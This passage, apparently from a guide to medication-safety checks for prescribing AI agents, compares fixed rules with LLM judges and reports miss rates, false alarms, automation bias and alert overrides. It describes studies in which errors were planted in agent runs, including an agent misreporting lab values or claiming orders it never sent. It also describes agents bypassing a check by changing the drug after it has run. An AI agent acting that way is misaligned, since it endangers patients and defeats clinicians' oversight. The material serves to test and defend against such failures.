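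Code can also help by leaving out text the model doesn't need. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested a cancer treatment planning system in which rules select one of nine guidelines for a model to follow. Agreement on treatment plans fell by 4.7 percentage points when a model selected the guideline instead, and by 15.7 points when the model was given all nine.

### Planted errors and the evidence a checker receives

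How well a model checks an agent's work also depends on which parts of that work it receives. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured this using MedAgentBench, the simulated record system from the earlier study of 23 rules. Ghafouri created 416 faulty runs, each by planting one error in a correct run, and had six open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters judge the faulty and correct runs separately.

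When the judges received only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell them from the faulty ones. Adding the agent's tool calls helped, but the judges still flagged about 40% of correct runs. When they also received the data the record system returned, false alarms fell to 7%.

Giving the judges the agent's reasoning did not improve their overall performance. It made them worse at detecting when the agent had misreported a lab value, perhaps because they gave less weight to the data when they also had a plausible explanation. A checker should therefore receive the record itself, and adding the agent's account of it helps little.

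The study compared the judges with a fixed program that checked the patient's identity, required lab tests, doses and reported values. In this comparison, the judges received the full run, including the agent's reasoning, and an error counted as caught if a majority of them flagged it.

| Planted error | Runs | Caught by the program | Caught by most judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
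| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Lab result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required lab test skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Lab value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never sent | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 71% | 87% |

The wrong codes are the clearest evidence for using a model. The program had no rule for checking whether a valid code was right for the task, while most judges noticed the mismatch every time. The program did better on skipped lab tests and misreported values, which require comparing each step with the record. Together, the program and the majority of judges caught 97% of the errors.

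MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3 27B with medical training, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. In Normand and colleagues' study, the same medical version scored slightly higher than the general one, so medical training is not a reliable guide to which model to choose. Some judges also passed errors they had found. In a review of 40 wrong "safe" verdicts, the judge's explanation included the contradiction between the reported value and the record in nine cases.

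The judges' overall false-alarm rate is about 6% when they see the full run, which still matters when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be right. If 5% of runs did, 63% of its warnings would be right.

None of the planted errors was an allergy conflict, and the medication orders mostly concerned potassium and magnesium. The study also used only correct runs that had passed the fixed program, so the program could not raise false alarms on them, and its real false-alarm rate is unknown.

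### Three ways to join a rule and a model

A developer who uses both has to decide what happens when they disagree.

**The rule overrides the model.** A BLOCK or PASS from the rule is final, and the model judges only the orders for which the rule returns UNKNOWN. Nobody can persuade the system to lift a block, but the model also can't correct an unnecessary block or stop an order that the rule passes because its tables don't cover the hazard.

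**The model is allowed to clear a rule's block.** It can reduce over-blocking by lifting blocks that make no sense for the patient, but it will sometimes lift a correct block and miss a hazard the rule had caught.

Letting either the rule or the model block an order catches the most hazards but also stops the largest number of safe orders.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 orders are hazardous. The rule catches 70% of hazards, the model catches 90%, and each wrongly flags 10% of safe orders. If their errors are unrelated and the rule never returns UNKNOWN, the three designs give these results:

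| Design | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | Safe orders blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule overrides the model | 70 | 30 | 90 |
| The model may clear a rule's block | 63 | 37 | 9 |
| Either can block | 97 | 3 | 171 |

The figures for "either can block" come from multiplying the chances of a miss. The rule misses 30% of hazards and the model misses 10% of those, so both miss 3%. In a real system, their errors may be related because the rule and the model often read the same record. For example, both will miss Joan's aspirin if nobody recorded it.

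Ghafouri's results are the closest measured comparison. The program alone caught 71% of the planted errors, the judges alone caught 87%, and the two together caught 97% when either could raise a flag. These rates imply that both caught the same error in about 61% of runs. If the judges could clear the program's flags, the share caught would fall from 71% to about 61%.

The NHS study shows why developers might still want a model to clear blocks. Its researchers used fixed safety rules to select some of the patients, and the clinician agreed that the rule's concern needed action in 51 of 73 cases (70%). The clinician agreed in every case involving two clear contraindications, such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller for someone with a peptic ulcer, though there were only 15 of these. Agreement fell to 7 in 10 for an antibiotic prescribed with warfarin and 5 in 10 for missing liver tests in patients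 on methotrexate.

The other 22 patients still can't be ignored, because the clinician found a different problem in 20 of them that the rule had not identified. A model that cleared the rule's flag might be right about the flag and still let a hazardous prescription through. The study also didn't test which flags a model would clear, so it can't show that a model would choose the same ones as the clinician. Another risk is that a model with the power to clear blocks may accept a patient's claim, such as Joan writing "my doctor says I've grown out of my allergy".

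A block can also lead to a warning instead of a refusal. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system for answering medical questions that must check a short table of contraindications before it writes anything. The table lists loperamide, a diarrhoea medicine, as contraindicated for a patient with a fever. If someone asks the system to translate a leaflet that recommends it for such a patient, the system can refuse or add a warning in the leaflet's language. A warning is suitable when a person will read the text, but not when an agent sends an order by itself.

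For an agent that writes orders, the best-supported choice is to let either the rule or the model block an order, and to let neither override the other's block. This causes extra false alarms, which should go to a clinician and not back to the agent as a reason to try another drug. The model can still help the clinician decide faster. When the rule blocks Joan's amoxicillin, the model can show how long ago she had the reaction, and the clinician can decide whether to test her for the allergy.

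## Missed hazards and how to measure them

Even when a rule and a model can each block an order, some hazards get past both. These hazards are hard to count because they trigger no warning and the record may look normal.

### What counts as a miss

An order is a missed hazard if three conditions hold:

1. The medicine conflicts with the patient's true condition, whatever the record contains.
2. The service's policy covers that kind of conflict.
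3. The check neither blocks the order nor hands it to a clinician before it takes effect.

Suppose Joan asks the agent to renew her warfarin. Her record doesn't include her daily aspirin, so the check finds no conflict and passes the renewal. The check worked as designed but still missed a hazard. A test that scored the result against the record would count the pass as correct.

The second condition separates gaps in the policy from failures of the check. If a policy covers only allergies and interactions, the check will pass a sedating antihistamine for a lorry driver. Such hazards need a separate count, or a service could improve its results by shortening its policy. Hong and colleagues' 0% unsafe rate covers only their 23 rules, so it leaves out any hazard those rules don't address.

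If the check catches a hazard and a person overrides it, the failure is in the review rather than the check. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had a language model screen 213 prescriptions for pharmacists at a Chinese teaching hospital. The model flagged all 62 that experts had judged inappropriate, a sensitivity of 100%. A pharmacist dismissed one of those warnings, so the sensitivity of the model and pharmacist together was 98%.

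An agent can also break a rule without endangering anyone, for example by sending Joan a suitable antibiotic without first restating her date of birth. Ghafouri gave each of the 416 planted errors one of four levels of potential harm, from no plausible effect on the patient to permanent injury or death. Only 12 were at the top level, so a checker could miss all of them and still catch 97% of the total. A test should therefore report misses by severity. Ghafouri assigned the levels by fixed rules, and no clinician reviewed them.

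The third condition counts a handoff to a clinician as a caught hazard, which makes sense only if a clinician is there to receive it. Whether handoffs count as catches can change a study's findings. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safety checks on 1,119 agent actions outside medicine and scored the results twice, once counting referrals to a human as catches and once not. Switching between the two methods reversed five conclusions.

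### Six causes of a miss

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fact absent | Nobody recorded Joan's aspirin, so her warfarin renewal passes | Ask the patient |
| Fact misread | The software matches "penicilin" to penicillamine, so amoxicillin passes | Keep the patient's words and confirm the match |
| No rule | The policy covers interactions, but nobody has programmed a test for them | Write the rule |
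| Rule too narrow | The rule looks for the word "penicillin", so Augmentin passes | Compare ingredients and drug classes |
| Check bypassed | The agent switches to co-trimoxazole after the check has run | Check the final order |
| Knowledge base out of date | The interaction table is older than a new warning about warfarin | Update the table |

A developer can usually find the cause of a missed hazard by replaying the order. If the final order never went through the check, the agent bypassed it. Otherwise, the developer enters the correct facts by hand and runs the check again. If it now blocks the order, the original facts were wrong or missing, and the developer can search the record to see whether they were absent or the software misread them. If the order still passes, the fault is in the rules or the tables.

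Replaying an order can prevent the wrong fix. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) compared a rule-based system with one that used a language model. The rule-based system found none of the true risks in "special populations", such as patients with weak kidneys, while the model-based system found most of them. The paper attributes this to a limit of rule-based logic, but also says that hospitals rarely store these facts in structured fields. A rule can compare a dose with a kidney test result if it receives the result, so writing more rules without supplying that data would not have helped.

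A model can also be given the right fact and not use it, which probably explains most of the allergy errors that Chen and colleagues reran. The remedy for this failure is to change how the software presents the record to the model.

### How small losses add up

A hazard has to pass several steps before a rule can catch it. The rates below are invented, and each applies only to the hazards that passed the previous step.

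| Step | Success rate | Hazards left, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has recorded the fact | 90% | 900 |
| The software extracts it correctly | 97% | 873 |
| The software gives it the right code | 98% | 856 |
| A rule covers the conflict | 95% | 813 |

A rule that never makes a mistake would therefore miss 187 of every 1,000 hazards. Of those 187 misses, 100 occur because nobody recorded the fact.

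Suppose a second check catches 90% of the hazards it has the facts to detect. If it gets complete facts from a separate source and its failures are independent of the first check's, it catches 90% of the 187, leaving about 19 hazards, or 1.9%.

If both checks read the same record, neither can catch the 100 hazards that nobody recorded. The second check also misses about 9 of the other 87, so 109 of the 1,000 hazards (10.9%) get past both checks, nearly six times as many as if the checks missed hazards independently.

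The general formula for two checks that share a record is:

Share of hazards missed = (1 − *r*) + *r* × *m₁* × *m₂*

Here *r* is the share of hazards whose facts are in the record, and *m₁* and *m₂* are the two checks' miss rates on those hazards. The formula assumes that the checks fail independently once they have the facts. In the example, *r* is 0.9, *m₁* is 0.097 and *m₂* is 0.1. Even a perfect second check would miss 10% of hazards, because their facts aren't in the record. Raising *r* to 0.98 without changing either check would cut the misses to about 3%. Asking patients about their medicines and allergies could therefore help more than buying a better model.

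### Do a rule and a model fail independently?

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains why developers stack safeguards. If five safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is one in ten billion. The chance is higher if the safeguards share a weakness, because their failures are then no longer independent.

Yang measured how far the failures of real checks depart from independence. One check consisted of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models that judged the same actions. The patterns and one model together missed 7 of 560 dangerous actions (1.3%), close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Two models that each missed 10.5% alone missed 5.2% together, compared with the 1.1% expected under independence. The second model therefore added much less protection than expected from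 its own miss rate.

Ghafouri's planted errors also fit this pattern. The program and the judges both missed about 3% of the errors, compared with about 3.8% expected if they had failed independently.

These results support pairing a rule with a model, but they apply only to the *m₁* × *m₂* part of the formula. Yang's checks all received the full text of the action they judged, and Ghafouri's judges received the data the record system had returned. Neither test included a fact that exists only outside the record, such as Joan's aspirin.

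### What a test with no misses proves

A check that catches all 200 hazardous cases in a test could still have a true miss rate above zero. If the true miss rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* cases is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A check that misses 1.5% of hazards would therefore catch all 200 about 5% of the time.

If a check misses none of *n* hazardous cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, known as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule's use in drug trials, where a side effect that no participant had may still occur once more people take the drug. For the medication check, the limit is 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%. At that rate, the check would miss 30 of 2,000 hazardous requests. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 hazardous cases without a miss.

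The limit also applies separately to each kind of hazard. If only 40 of the 200 cases involve allergies, the miss rate for allergies could be as high as 7.5%. And the cases have to differ, since 200 versions of "penicillin allergy, amoxicillin order" test little more than one lookup.

Liu and colleagues' perfect score has both limits. It comes from 62 faulty prescriptions, which gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of 94.2% to 100%, so the model could be missing almost 6% of such prescriptions. All 62 were wrong for the diagnosis, wrongly dosed or duplicated. None had a significant drug interaction or a confirmed contraindication, and the system had no access to patients' allergies or earlier medicines, so the score is no evidence that the model would protect Joan.

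Severe errors are often too few to support a strong conclusion. When Ghafouri's judges received the agent's tool calls but not the record system's data, they missed none of the 12 most harmful errors. The paper gives a confidence interval of 0 to 0, but this interval came from resampling those same cases, which can only produce zeros when none was missed. By the formula above, no misses in 12 cases is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 22%. The judges also raised false alarms on about two in five correct runs.

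Auditing live orders is harder still, because the check can miss many hazards even when an audit finds none. Suppose a pharmacist reviews 300 orders that the check passed and finds no hazards. By the rule of three, up to 1% of passed orders could still be hazardous, at 95% confidence. If 50 of every 1,000 orders are hazardous and the check passes about 900, that 1% is 9 orders, so the check could be missing 18% of the hazards.

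### Simulated unsafe orders in US hospitals

Hospital ordering software has been through many more tests of this kind than agents have. The Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that publishes hospital safety results, runs one every year. Hospital staff enter 10 to 14 invented patients into their live record system, with details such as age, allergies, diagnoses and lab results. A clinician then orders medicines that would harm these patients and notes every warning or block. Experts based almost all the orders on real cases in which patients were injured or died. The score is the share of unsafe orders that trigger a warning or block, so it measures sensitivity. The test also includes harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings on them.

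*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed ten years of software safety test results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, so the software still missed about a third of the unsafe orders. In 2018 it caught 98.4% of allergy conflicts but only 33.2% of conflicts between a drug and a diagnosis. Hospitals chose whether to take part, and the study kept the better score when a hospital took the test twice in a year, so performance across all hospitals was probably worse.

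A high miss rate can come from poor drug data or from the way a hospital uses it. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* by testing the drug database Medi-Span by itself, with every warning switched on, and comparing its results with those of hospitals that used the same product.

| Unsafe order | Medi-Span alone | Hospital average, 2018 |
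|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with an allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Interacts with another drug | 100% | 78.0% |
| Conflicts with a diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Given by the wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| Could be fatal | 100% | 81.2% |
| Overall score | 94% | 65.7% |

Two of the five researchers work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells Medi-Span, and the product was tested on only one version of the test. But the gap is large, and hospitals using the same database scored anywhere from 24.2% to 100%. Co and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to local choices, such as switching off warnings or raising the severity at which they appear. Missing information also contributes. Medi-Span can warn about drugs that harm a fetus, but most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date in the record.

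The results for wrong routes are the opposite. Medi-Span's editors had left out some unlikely scenarios, so the database had no rule for them. Many hospitals prevent these errors by removing the dangerous option from the order form. For example, the cancer drug vincristine is fatal if injected into the spine, so some hospitals' software offers it only for injection or infusion into a vein. A developer could build an agent's ordering tool the same way, so that the agent cannot enter the dangerous order.

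Scores have since risen to about 75%, but they still vary widely between hospitals. In the 2024 test, 16 hospitals in one group scored between 26% and 89%, even though they used the same record system and drug database. The Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool Guidance* (2025) sets a modest standard, requiring warnings for at least 60% of frequent serious medication errors.

An agent that relies on a hospital's existing warnings will have the same gaps, because a warning the hospital has switched off can't stop the agent either. A supplier's test results therefore can't replace a test at each site. Co and colleagues recommend that hospitals test AI ordering tools in a similar way at least once a year.

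The near-perfect allergy scores transfer less well to agents. Staff enter each invented patient's allergy into the record before the test begins, so the recording rate from the earlier example is 100%. In the test, a clinician also picks the drug, whereas an agent may have to work out what Joan means by "my usual Augmentin". The test counts a warning as a success even if a doctor could click past it, but for an agent that acts alone, only a block or a handoff should count.

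### Interaction databases that disagree

Even with every warning switched on, a check can catch only the interactions its database lists. *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions* (Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues, 2017) combined the tables of three US products. Of 8.6 million interacting pairs, 79% appeared in only one product and 5% in all three. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources*, a later comparison of European and US sources, found that 78% of 121,351 pairs appeared in only one source.

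The products differ much less on the most dangerous combinations. Each of the three covered at least 99.8% of the alerts that ONC's reference list of highly significant interactions would have produced on a set of prescriptions. Much of the difference between the products is therefore in how many lesser interactions they include. On the same prescriptions, they would have raised 25, 84 and 145 alerts per 1,000.

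Blood thinners such as Joan's warfarin interact with many drugs, and the databases disagree about these interactions too. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* compared three databases used in Switzerland on six blood thinners, two of them close relatives of warfarin. Only 13.2% of the 2,496 interactions were in all three. One database listed 1,912 and another listed 783.

Severity ratings can matter as much as the listings, because many systems act only above a chosen level. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Micromedex rated 65 of 107 interactions as major, while Lexicomp rated 17 as major. If a developer switched a check that blocks major interactions from Micromedex to Lexicomp, the check would block about a quarter as many of these interactions, with no change to the code.

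These figures are not miss rates, because an interaction that only one database lists could be a hazard that the others miss or a trivial warning that they rightly omit. Some differences do look like gaps. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* found three interactions that one database rated as severe and another, Stockley's, did not detect. One was between cannabidiol and the antidepressant sertraline.

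The disagreement also affects how to test an agent. If a developer writes test cases from the same database that the check uses, the test will omit any interaction missing from the database, and the check can score 100% despite the gap. The cases should come from a different source, and a pharmacist should settle any conflicts.

### When the software wrongly stays silent

A person may still catch a hazard that the checks miss. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested whether software that fails to warn of a hazard makes people less likely to catch it. They gave 120 senior medical students nine invented patients each, with a list of medicines to prescribe for each patient. One medicine on every list was clearly dangerous for that patient.

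| Software | Dangerous medicines that students missed |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Warned about the dangerous medicine | 8.3% |
| Gave no warning about it, and a false warning about a safe one | 77.8% |

The students did worse with faulty software than with none, even though they had been told that the alerts were sometimes wrong and that they should check a drug reference. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a missing alert, because the faulty software also gave a false one. Some students may have acted on the false alert and assumed they had found the problem.

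*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analysed how the same students used the drug reference. Among those who opened it, students without software spent 34% of their time reading it, compared with 27% for those with faulty software and 18% for those with correct software. With faulty software, 46% of participants missed the error despite opening the entry that would have revealed it.

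Working doctors may do better than students, but experience probably doesn't remove the bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment tested wrong advice, which may influence people differently from a missing warning.

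A reviewer acts as a second check, but the reviewer's failures depend on the first. Suppose the reviewers of the invented check that catches 81% of hazards behave like Lyell and colleagues' students. They would override warnings for about 7% of all hazards and miss another 15% when the check gave no warning, so about 21% would get through. If the lack of a warning had no effect on them, the total would be about 16%. Both figures are well below the 49% that the students missed without software, so an imperfect check can still be worth having. At these rates, reviewers would miss more hazards with the check than without it only if it caught fewer than about 41% of all hazards.

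It is uncertain how strongly automation bias affects people who review an agent's orders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A clinician who approves an agent's finished order has also done less of the work than a student who entered each medicine by hand, which could make a hazard harder to notice. If no clinician reviews the order, the relevant measure is the check's own miss rate.

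### Building a test set that includes wrong records

A sound test set needs two descriptions of every patient: the truth, which only the scorer has, and the record, which the check reads. Suppose the test's author decides that Joan really is allergic to penicillin, and she asks for amoxicillin. The author can then vary the record:

| Joan's record | Correct response |
|---|---|
| A coded penicillin allergy | Block |
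| An empty allergy list, but a nurse's note describes the reaction | Block, or ask Joan |
| An empty allergy list and no note | Ask Joan |
| "No known drug allergies", entered by mistake | Ask Joan |

The pseudocode check lets the last of these through because the record contains a definite answer. A service may reasonably decide not to question every patient whose record looks complete, but the test should still count this as a miss. The cases also need a simulated patient who can answer questions, as in GeriMedBench, or the agent cannot discover the allergy.

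Test writers can produce such cases systematically. *PSEBench* (2026), a benchmark for sorting reports of patient harm, lists the facts that each verdict depends on and then creates versions with one fact removed. One version describes a severe outcome after a medicine but doesn't establish whether anyone already knew of an allergy or interaction. A medication test could remove the allergy, kidney result or current medicines in the same way.

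Each hazardous case also needs a safe counterpart that differs in one decisive fact. Ghafouri scores a judge on such pairs by counting the pairs in which it flags only the faulty run, subtracting those in which it flags only the correct run, and dividing by the total number of pairs. A judge that flags everything therefore scores zero. Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as changing the sequence of fields in an order, to see whether judges reacted to any change at all.

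The pairs should include subtle differences as well as obvious ones. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* found that models do well when a patient detail points directly to a familiar contraindication, but poorly when a detail should narrow or cancel a warning. In those cases, their reasoning often mentions the changed detail, but the verdict stays the same.

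The test has to follow each request through to the final order, including any substitutions, and should also record the steps the agent took. MedAgentBench's grader accepted all 38 runs in which Ghafouri had deleted a required lab test, because the order and the final answer were unchanged. The order happened to be right in those runs, but an agent that skips the lab test will sooner or later give potassium to a patient who already has too much.

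Experts can miss hazards too. After the main analysis, Liu and colleagues asked their panel to re-examine prescriptions it had approved but a pharmacist or the model had flagged, and the panel changed its verdict on three. This review could not reveal hazards that everyone had missed, so the panel should also re-examine a random sample of the prescriptions that nobody flagged.

Developers shouldn't be able to tune the check to the test. For this reason, Leapfrog gives each hospital a slightly different set of test orders from a larger pool. A new set is also useful after any change to the model, the drug database or the warning settings.

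The share of wrong records in the test has to match the clinic's share, or the developer has to reweight the results. Suppose a check misses 2% of hazards when the record is right and 95% when the decisive fact is missing. Its overall miss rate is about 11% if one hazard in ten has a missing fact, and about 30% if three in ten do. A clinic can estimate its own share by phoning a random sample of patients, asking about their allergies and everything they take, and comparing the answers with their records.

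## Safe medicines that the check refuses

A check can miss fewer hazards by blocking more orders, but it will also block some medicines that the patient could safely take. This over-blocking includes delays, such as a weekend's wait for a clinician, as well as refusals.

Over-blocking can be hard to tell from a justified precaution. Suppose a check holds an antibiotic because the patient's allergy list is empty, and she then confirms that she has no allergies. The hold was reasonable given the record, but it still counts as a false positive because she had to wait for a safe medicine. The way to prevent it is to ask her about allergies earlier. If the record had already shown that the drug was safe, the rule itself would need fixing.

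A warning can be useful even when the doctor doesn't change the order. For example, a doctor who prescribes an antibiotic to someone on warfarin may keep the prescription and book an extra blood test. Hospital statistics often record only whether the doctor changed the order, so they can make such a warning look like a false alarm.

### Why wrong blocks outnumber right ones

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are hazardous. Its check has a sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

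| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Safe | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |

Safe requests outnumber hazardous ones by 99 to 1, so only about 9% of the 1,087 blocks are correct. The check also misses three hazards, but even at 100% sensitivity, only about 9% of blocks (100 of 1,090) would be correct. For half the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1%, well below the 7% or more that most trained checkers in *MedGuardBench* had on written cases.

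Hospital software can produce a similar proportion of false alarms. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined an emergency department in Seoul where the software raised 10.5 alerts per 100 medication orders. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse compared 382 of the alerts with the patients' records and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers left out drug interactions and picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts was probably higher. The doctors also responded wrongly to 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. Frequent false alarms may therefore lead to missed hazards too, because people learn to ignore the software.

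### How often clinicians override warnings

The largest recent count of allergy alerts comes from the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, analysed 101,492 alerts from 2023 and found that prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The prescribed drug was the same as the recorded allergen in only 9.7% of alerts. The rest fired because the two drugs shared a class or an allergen group.

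In 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% they had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that software could suppress many of these alerts. But a record that a nurse gave the drug doesn't prove the patient tolerated it. The researchers also acknowledge that prescribers may override alerts out of habit. Their figures support this, since prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, almost the same share as for milder ones.

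Clinicians override drug interaction alerts somewhat less often. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, too widely for one figure to represent how often clinicians are right to override. Only five of the studies measured what happened to patients.

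That spread is partly due to differences in which alerts the software shows and which overrides the researchers examine. The two Boston hospitals in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had removed many unimportant interaction alerts, and their prescribers accepted 40% of the rest. Reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate, but they sampled only the prescribers who overrode alerts most often. Some of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp drop in blood pressure. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that clinicians in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of alerts, and that allergy alerts were among those most often overridden inappropriately.

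A doctor's decision to override or accept an alert therefore doesn't prove whether the alert was right. The Seoul logs listed 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted, but in at least 155 of those 182 cases the doctor later ordered the same drug. A developer who counts an agent's blocked orders should likewise check whether the patient got the drug some other way.

Some alerts are wrong about the medicine itself. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists reviewed 647 alerts, most of them rated severe, and judged the content of 17.3% inappropriate. For example, 28 alerts warned of excess potassium from products that contain very little of it. The other 82.7% were sound as general statements about a drug but could still be irrelevant to the patient.

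Clinicians can be much more willing to accept alerts based on a fact about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts* covers alerts for people whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). They accepted only 40% when the patient had a previous painkiller of this type on record, which implies about 96% for everyone else. Clinicians seem to give a lot of weight to whether the patient has taken the drug before, which most allergy rules don't check.

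### Penicillin labels

A penicillin label is an entry in a patient's record stating that they are allergic to penicillin. *Widening access to penicillin allergy assessment in the United Kingdom* (Porter, Roleston and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 to 8% of adults registered with a family doctor in England have one, compared with 2% of people in the Netherlands and 13% in the US. Among hospital patients, 15 to 20% have one. About 90% of people with a label turn out not to be allergic when a clinician assesses them, so Porter and colleagues estimate that more than 3.5 million adults in England have an incorrect label.

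*De-Labelling Penicillin Allergies in the Paediatric Emergency Department* reports that 75% of penicillin allergy labels start before the age of three. A sick child may get a rash from a virus while taking an antibiotic, and the parents or the doctor blame the drug. Other labels record a side effect or an allergy that has since faded.

The standard way to find out whether a patient is allergic to penicillin is an oral challenge, in which the patient takes a dose under supervision. *Penicillin allergy assessment pathway versus usual clinical care for primary care patients* (Sandoe, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this approach with 823 adults from 51 English general practices. Clinicians tested 365 people in the assessment group, some with a skin test first, and 335 (92%) had no allergic reaction. Over the next year, 18% of the assessment group received a penicillin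 for an infection it treats best, compared with 3% of the usual-care group.

The trial recruited only people at low risk of a serious reaction. It excluded anyone with a history of anaphylaxis, severe blistering, symptoms within an hour of the first dose, or widespread hives in the first three days of a course. The 92% figure therefore doesn't apply to everyone with an allergy label.

Removing a label also takes administrative work. Of the people tested in the trial, 92% tested negative, but 76% no longer had a label three months after joining, and 88% after twelve months. Until someone updates the record, a check that reads it will keep blocking a drug the patient has safely taken in a clinic.

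### Harm from the substitute antibiotics

A patient who can't have penicillin usually gets another antibiotic, which may work less well or cause more side effects. *Penicillin allergy labels increase risks of MRSA colonization, surgical site infections* (Keum, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 125,792 US children who had a penicillin allergy label with the same number of similar children who did not.

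| Outcome | With a label | Without a label |
|---|---|---|
| Carried MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Infection after surgery | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Died from any cause | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The label may not have caused all of this difference. Children who are often ill take more antibiotics, which gives them more chances to get a label, and the study matched children on only a few illnesses. The English trial avoids this problem because it assigned people at random, and it found no significant difference in treatment failure, hospital admissions or deaths. But Sandoe and colleagues had switched their main measure from treatment failure to prescribing when the pandemic slowed recruitment, so the trial was probably too small to detect a modest health benefit. The evidence that labels change which drugs people get is stronger than the evidence that removing labels improves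 health.

In surgery, the substitutes for penicillin can themselves cause allergic reactions, which the block is meant to prevent. *Penicillin allergy de‐labelling by non‐allergy specialists in the elective surgical setting* notes that some, such as teicoplanin, trigger these reactions more often. It also cites research in which patients labelled as allergic to penicillin had 50% higher odds of a surgical site infection.

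### Taking a warning out of the software

Many hospitals' software also warns against cephalosporins for patients with a penicillin label, although the risk is low for drugs such as cefazolin. Three hospitals in Rochester, New York, removed this warning entirely in 2023. In *Cephalosporin use and patient outcomes following removal of penicillin–cephalosporin cross-reactivity alerts*, Zimmer, Zagari and colleagues (2026) studied 235 patients with higher-risk labels, most of whom had anaphylaxis on record. The share who got a cephalosporin rose from 27% to 67%, while use of vancomycin and clindamycin fell.

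None of them had an allergic reaction to a cephalosporin. About 110 received one in their first course of treatment, so by the rule of three the true reaction rate could be as high as 2.7%. Nobody treated after the change had the most severe type of label, such as a past blistering skin reaction, so the study provides no evidence for dropping the warning for those patients.

The hospitals had also updated their guidelines and trained staff, which may explain part of the increase. When six hospitals around St. Louis silenced the warning for patients with non-serious labels, the effect was much smaller. In *Impact of silencing automated penicillin cross-reactivity alerts on perioperative antibiotic prescribing*, Durkin, Nordman and colleagues (2025) found that cefazolin use before surgery rose from 33% to 39% in these patients, while it stayed at 55% among patients without a label. The rate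 of surgical infections didn't change significantly.

Something similar could happen with an agent. Editing the cross-reactivity table would remove the block immediately, but the language model that chooses the drug might still avoid cefazolin because older medical texts in its training data advise against it. A developer should test which drugs the agent proposes as well as which ones the check blocks.

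### Drug categories that are too broad

A rule can also block safe medicines because it groups unlike drugs. The standard international classification of medicines, ATC, has five levels, from body system down to individual substance. Aspirin for pain and paracetamol are in the same group at the third level but in separate groups at the fourth. A rule that applied aspirin's interaction with warfarin to the whole third-level group would stop Joan from getting paracetamol, which is usually the safer painkiller for her.

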